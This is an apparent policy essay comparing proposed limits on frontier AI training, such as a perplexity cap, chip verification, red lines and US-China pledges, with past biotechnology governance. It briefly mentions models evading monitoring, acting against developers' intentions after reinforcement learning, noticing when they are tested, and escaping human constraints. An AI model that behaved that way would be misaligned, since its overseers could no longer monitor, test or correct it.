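OpenAI's proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text and does take better algorithms into account. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge quantity of text. In reinforcement learning, developers then reward it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, so developers should track its perplexity. He made the proposal on 22 November, and Altman and Brockman adopted it eight days later.

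The calculation is simple. The computer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. Take the probability *p* that it gave to each token that really came next. The log-perplexity over *N* tokens is the average of the negative logarithms:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Machine-learning researchers also call this score the pretraining loss.

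Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first score that they will not pass until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Cotra and Denain's figures suggest that such a limit might gain little time. They work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and fitted lines to the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's code. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, OpenAI would take about seven weeks to cross Pachocki's window, rather than the eleven months it would have taken at the old rate. By comparison, the Geneva talks on biological weapons have already taken four years.

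These rates may not be reliable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve partly reflects how OpenAI made the measurements, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts Ord is right but does not rule it out.

Companies also can't compare their scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a fixed limit than they really were. OpenAI's staff replied that this is easy to correct, and they are probably right, since companies can average over characters instead of tokens. Agreeing on a test may be harder, because OpenAI tested on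 its own private code, which it is unlikely to want to share with Anthropic, let alone with a company in Beijing.

### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes Pachocki's openness and publishes Anthropic's own scores. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but thinks that using loss as a limit has serious drawbacks.

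His first objection is that perplexity leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's general measure of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved a great deal.

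Kaplan also argues that companies could cheat very easily, by adjusting the training so that the model's score gets worse but the model doesn't. A limit on ability gives every company a reason to score badly, and deliberately lowering a score is much easier than inflating one. In the LessWrong post, Manheim accepts this but thinks most other measures would be even easier to manipulate. An inspector could test the model again on new text, provided that the company handed over the real model.

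The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks for this kind of training, and it has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objection holds, because the limit would leave out half of the training. Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz had both made the same criticism before him.

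Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure in a way that stays useful. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting results, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested, which may also make test scores less trustworthy.

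Landymore reports that Anthropic has adopted a rule to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. The limit for embryos is also 14 days, presumably by coincidence. To check that Anthropic had followed its rule, an outsider would have to know when the model was finished and what it was doing in the meantime. The date of fertilisation is hard to change, whereas a company can decide for itself when a model counts as new.

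### What outsiders can see

Breaches of limits on biology have usually come to light after the damage was done, as with He Jiankui's twins and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. Training the largest AI models, however, requires large data centres. The biggest use as much electricity as a city, and rival states can watch their construction by satellite. A government could therefore find the computing capacity before anyone used it to train a forbidden model.

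But satellite images don't show what the computers are doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, much as a fermenting tank can be used to brew beer or grow anthrax. Kaplan's charts showed how much can go on unseen, because they included three models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. The latest scored well above the best one on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese news report. Outsiders learned about the August model some months later, and only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

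Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide up their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk staff. The public would learn far more than it knows now. But this depends on the company's consent, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust evaluators invited by the other side's companies.

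Rival governments have accepted closer scrutiny than this. Wasil and colleagues describe how, under the first START treaty, American and Russian inspectors continuously monitored some of each other's facilities and could examine any vehicle or container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. The size of missiles made these inspections easier, whereas a trained AI model is a file that someone could carry out of a building on a pocket-sized drive.

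For this reason, much of the research on verifying AI agreements concentrates on chips rather than models. One idea is an international register of where advanced chips are. Another is to have chips or network equipment keep records that are hard to forge. An inspector could compare these records with a company's account of what it trained, and perhaps rerun small parts of the training to check that the results match. It is difficult to do this without exposing the company's methods. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment, and much of this technology is still experimental.

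### Why AI may be harder to limit than any of these technologies

Each of the features that make AI hard to limit has a precedent among the earlier cases. Modified crops were profitable, the Soviet Union thought biological weapons were worth having, and inspectors could not tell a vaccine factory from a weapons plant without knowing its purpose. But none of those technologies had all of these features. Governments let the trade in modified crops continue, and they dealt with the military risk of germs by relying on other weapons. Neither solution would help much with an AI system that was dangerous wherever somebody built it and might determine who wins a war.

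Failure would also be harder to reverse. He Jiankui's experiment led to the birth of three gene-edited children, and other scientists could choose not to repeat it. If somebody steals or publishes a dangerous AI model, anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it, and no government can recall the copies. Vermeer makes a similar point about nuclear secrets, which nobody could take back once they had leaked. But a country that stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium.

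Unlike cloning, AI can help to defeat the limits on it, because AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even if companies don't use much more compute, so the amount of compute that inspectors would have to look for could keep shrinking.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, draws a gloomy conclusion from his disclosure. Many plans for an international agreement assume that dangerous models need enormous data centres, so that governments can watch those and ignore everything else. One plan even treated it as safe to publish better algorithms, because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster of computers large enough to use them. If a leading model needs fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total, the commenter fears, unmonitored computers may soon be enough, or may be already.

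### Where AI may be easier to limit

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that McCandlish had said only "most" of the models. Anthropic's largest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even 10²⁵ operations would take a laptop more than 300,000 years at a trillion operations a second. For now, building one of the best models requires thousands of specialised chips, which is why Aguirre proposes to control their supply. A scientist can edit an embryo with only a fertility clinic and a kit that many suppliers sell.

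A limit on the next generation of AI could also leave people with most of what they already have, whereas a ban on research cloning would have denied patients the whole of a hoped-for treatment. Companies could still sell the current generation of AI, and could probably find new uses for it for years. Vermeer suggests going further, with an agency that shares the benefits of AI with other countries so that they have less reason to build their own. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies already help their members with peaceful uses.

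Governments would not have to settle a moral question as deep as the one that prevented a cloning treaty, either. Costa Rica and Britain could not compromise over whether an embryo is a person. The United States and China seriously disagree about who should lead in AI, but neither objects in principle to keeping it under human control. If the main danger is that people lose control of AI, a government that cheats also endangers itself. Allowing research cloning never endangered a country in this way, and storing anthrax did so only partly. This danger would do little to deter a government that was confident it could control whatever it built.

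The heads of the leading AI companies are asking for limits, which is also unusual. American drug companies wanted inspectors kept out, and seed exporters fought the Cartagena Protocol until the last night of negotiations. Asking is easy, and a company that is ahead may want rules that keep it there. But some AI companies have also slowed their own work. OpenAI says that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and Landymore reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its security. Scientists held back for about seven months before Asilomar, but they had no shareholders to answer to.

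Most of these advantages depend on hardware. Kaplan and McCandlish both say that compute is still among the most important resources in AI research, so a limit on chips would constrain that research today. Vermeer warned that if people could one day build dangerous models on general-purpose computers, governments might have nothing physical left to control. They would then have to rely on shared norms, as with genetic engineering, where one scientist in Shenzhen was able to break them.

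## What agreements on artificial intelligence have borrowed, and how they have fared

Governments, scientists and companies have already tried to govern AI with most of the methods they used for biotechnology. None of these efforts has yet produced a binding limit that covers both the United States and China.

| AI agreement or proposal | Closest biotechnology model | Binding? | American and Chinese involvement |
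|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI principles (2017) | Asilomar guidelines of 1975 | No | Individuals, mostly Western |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | UNESCO's 1997 declaration | No | China adopted it; the United States was outside UNESCO |
| Chinese and Western scientists' dialogues (since 2023) | The 2015 gene-editing summit | No | Scientists from both |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Oviedo Convention | Yes, once in force | The United States has signed; China has not |
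| Statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | The 1997 ban on reproductive cloning | No | Both leaders |
| Channel for AI incidents (2026) | Consultations under the Biological Weapons Convention | No | Both governments |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | The campaign for a UN cloning treaty | No | People from both, but neither government |
| Proposals to pace AI (2026) | The 1974 pause; licensing of embryo research | Not yet | Mostly American |

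### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO produced its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in much the same way as its 1997 declaration on the human genome. A group of 24 experts wrote a draft in 2020, government officials revised it in 2021, and all 193 members accepted it that November. It is not legally binding, but members are supposed to report every four years on what they have done to carry it out.

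The members agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result), but they defined neither term. China accepted the text while running one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras, presumably because its officials regard the cameras as ordinary policing. They can also point out that China's "social credit" system doesn't give every citizen a national score, although some Western newspapers have reported that it does.

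No government is known to have ended a surveillance programme because of UNESCO's recommendation. The European Union has since banned social scoring and some uses of facial recognition, but the European Commission proposed those bans in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members voted. UNESCO has had more effect as an adviser, helping dozens of governments review their AI laws and institutions, much as it promoted ethics committees after 1997.

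In 1997 the members clearly condemned one act that no government wanted, and were vague about the rest. In 2021 they condemned practices that some of them were engaged in. They worded the ban itself vaguely, as the UN had done with cloning in 2005, and the text passed easily because nobody insisted on settling what it meant.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 has a lot in common with the Oviedo Convention. Both set minimum standards, leave room for later agreements on particular subjects, and are open to non-European states that helped to write them. But the AI convention has attracted more powerful signatories, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain. None of these four signed the Oviedo Convention, although the first three helped to prepare it.

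The signatories gave up little. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to AI that protects national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The convention would therefore not cover many of the models that worry people most while companies were building them.

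Governments must apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to their own agencies and contractors. For other private companies, they can apply the same principles, as Norway chose to do, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treaty's approach to companies partly to states having negotiated it within the Council of Europe. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that the duties concerning companies are unclear, which matters because companies develop so much of the technology.

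Parties to the Oviedo Convention accepted an outright ban on heritable changes to the genome, while parties to the AI convention are required only to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, describes this as a moratorium, but a government could comply by assessing the need and finding none.

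The convention is not yet in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, listed 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the European Union that May. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. Oviedo took two years and eight months to come into force, so this isn't unusually slow. China did not help write the AI convention, so it can join only once the convention is in force, and only if every party agrees to invite it.

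Oviedo mostly attracted states that already followed its main rules. The Council's AI convention has attracted more powerful signatories, probably because it asked for less, so even a long list of ratifications would be weak evidence that anyone had restrained AI. The convention also exempts defence, the area where the United States and China most need an agreement.

### Scientists' principles and dialogues

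In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute borrowed both the biologists' method and their venue. It invited AI researchers, executives and academics to Asilomar and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported. Several thousand people, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, later signed the resulting 23 principles. One of these is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

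The biologists of 1975 decided which experiments needed which kind of laboratory, and the National Institutes of Health could deny funding to anyone who disobeyed. No AI principle required a company to delay a particular model, and no single funder paid for most of the field. The companies whose leaders signed went on to compete harder than before.

Chinese and Western scientists have since tried to agree on something firmer. Their International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, participants including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Some of the Chinese participants advise their government, so they probably have more influence than Bayev had in Moscow.

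The exception for human approval is broad. AI systems already do part of the research on their successors, and a company can say that its staff approved the work. If approval can be a standing instruction to thousands of AI agents, the limit would hardly slow the process the scientists were worried about. The line between embryo research and pregnancy was clearer because it didn't depend on whether anyone had approved the work.

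Companies came closest to adopting such limits as rules at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where twenty of them promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. But each company sets its own threshold and judges its own compliance. Asilomar's rules for recombinant DNA lasted because a public body took them over, and no public body has done the same for these promises.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

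The two governments reached their most specific agreement on AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Like UNESCO's prohibition on reproductive cloning, this is a narrow prohibition of an act that both sides already opposed, and they did not have to agree on anything else. American policy had required human control since 2022, and hardly any leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war without human approval.

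The agreement may well hold for that reason, but nobody can check it, because the software in a nuclear command system is among a country's best-kept secrets. The agreement also doesn't stop either country from using AI to interpret radar warnings. A president with ten minutes to decide might then control the decision only by accepting or rejecting a computer's conclusion.

Donald Trump and Xi added nothing comparable when they met in South Korea in October 2025, but they have met three times in 2026. After their May summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that China confirmed only a dialogue between governments. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left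 unresolved* thinks Beijing has an incentive to cooperate because it fears that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and leave Chinese networks exposed.

In September the leaders agreed in Washington to establish the dialogue and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The difference in wording does no harm, because it does not change what either side must do.

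The bigger gap is that neither government has said what counts as an incident (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Such a channel is much less useful when one government has something to hide. When American officials asked about Sverdlovsk under the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet officials answered with a false story. A channel is still useful when both governments want to prevent a misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent from one country accidentally breaks into the other's power grid.

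The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", a much smaller category. A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but comply with the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

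Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that this competition would not affect the military pledge. He may be right about the pledge, since it requires so little. But after half a century, export controls remain one of the worst disputes in the Geneva talks on biological weapons, and a broader AI agreement would run into the same dispute almost immediately. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

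### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable and enforceable prohibitions. The non-profits French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for developing CRISPR, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Yao and several other Chinese scientists also signed, as did Z.ai, a Chinese AI company.

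The organisers argue that red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because even rivals want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. This is plausible for some of the campaign's examples, such as human control of nuclear weapons, which both governments have accepted, and a ban on AI systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction.

Governments do not agree on other examples on the list, such as limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The organisers mention that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on both from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, so at least one of the governments they need to persuade evidently did not want those limits. The campaign doesn't endorse any specific line and leaves scientists and diplomats to choose. That helps to attract signatures, but the UN's cloning talks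 broke down over which lines to draw.

Developers may also be unable to prove that they comply. The post on the OECD's website, which supports the campaign, argues that they should have to show in advance that their systems will not cross a red line, but concedes that the developers of many current language models "probably" cannot. If they can't, a strict version of the rule would keep much of the industry's present technology off the market, which goes far beyond the minimum that rivals could accept. Supporters can reply that nuclear plants face a similar test, and that people shouldn't have to run a grave risk because engineers don't understand their own machines. This is a good argument for the rule, but it doesn't make Washington and Beijing likely to agree to it.

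The organisers' history is selective. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as proof that enemies could cooperate "at the height of the Cold War", but both superpowers accepted these treaties between 1968 and 1972, when relations were improving. The Soviet Union also set up Biopreparat the year after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The organisers credit the UN's 2005 declaration on cloning with creating "a crucial global norm", but 34 states voted against it, and its drafters narrowly rejected a plain call to ban reproductive cloning. UNESCO's 1997 declaration would have been a better example.

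People who propose treaties on artificial intelligence want an independent body to check compliance, because the lack of one is the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention. Their strongest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

The campaign will almost certainly miss its 2026 deadline. The organisers had suggested that a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by ministers to launch them, would be enough to meet it. By early December governments had produced neither. The organisers report that participants at each of their six workshops, held in five countries, independently named the same six kinds of danger. This is encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines probably agree more than their governments do. Fifteen months was also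 very little time, as the slow talks on biological weapons in Geneva show.

### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

The letter can be compared with the one Paul Berg and his colleagues published in 1974. Berg's group postponed their own experiments and asked others to do the same, so their pause began at once. The AI employees asked the government to act and kept working. They had some excuse, because an engineer who stops work is easily replaced and a company that stops alone may fall behind. They also asked for tools to verify a limit before the limit itself, whereas the negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention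 agreed on a ban that nobody could verify and never managed to add inspections later.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out his plan for legislation. Leading companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block dangerous training.

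This is closer to the licensing of embryo research than to Asilomar. Japan's new law on embryo-editing research also relies on a waiting period, of 60 days. Licensing has worked well in Britain, where researchers still keep to the 14-day limit. But such laws apply only in the country that passes them. Companies that want to edit embryos have already considered operating in Honduras and the United Arab Emirates, and a Chinese AI company would not need to move to escape an American law. Unless China adopted a similar rule, American companies would have to wait while their main foreign rivals carried on.

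David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that the plan is "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that will keep out competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is reasonable, because the cost of getting modified crops approved is one reason a few large companies came to dominate that market. Legislators could reduce the danger by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, which small companies can't afford to train. A waiting period would also delay Anthropic's own work. Even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfish, the government would still have to decide whether the risk is real.

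Some Chinese officials seem to take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on LessWrong, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation on AI and safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

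An essay does not bind the Chinese government, and even a government's public support for a ban can be insincere. The Soviet Union publicly supported the ban on biological weapons while it was building more of them. Still, warnings of this kind sometimes become policy in China. China adopted the conditions that the 2015 summit in Washington set for heritable genome editing as official guidance, but only nine years later and after a scandal. It also had no military reason to delay, as it might with artificial intelligence.
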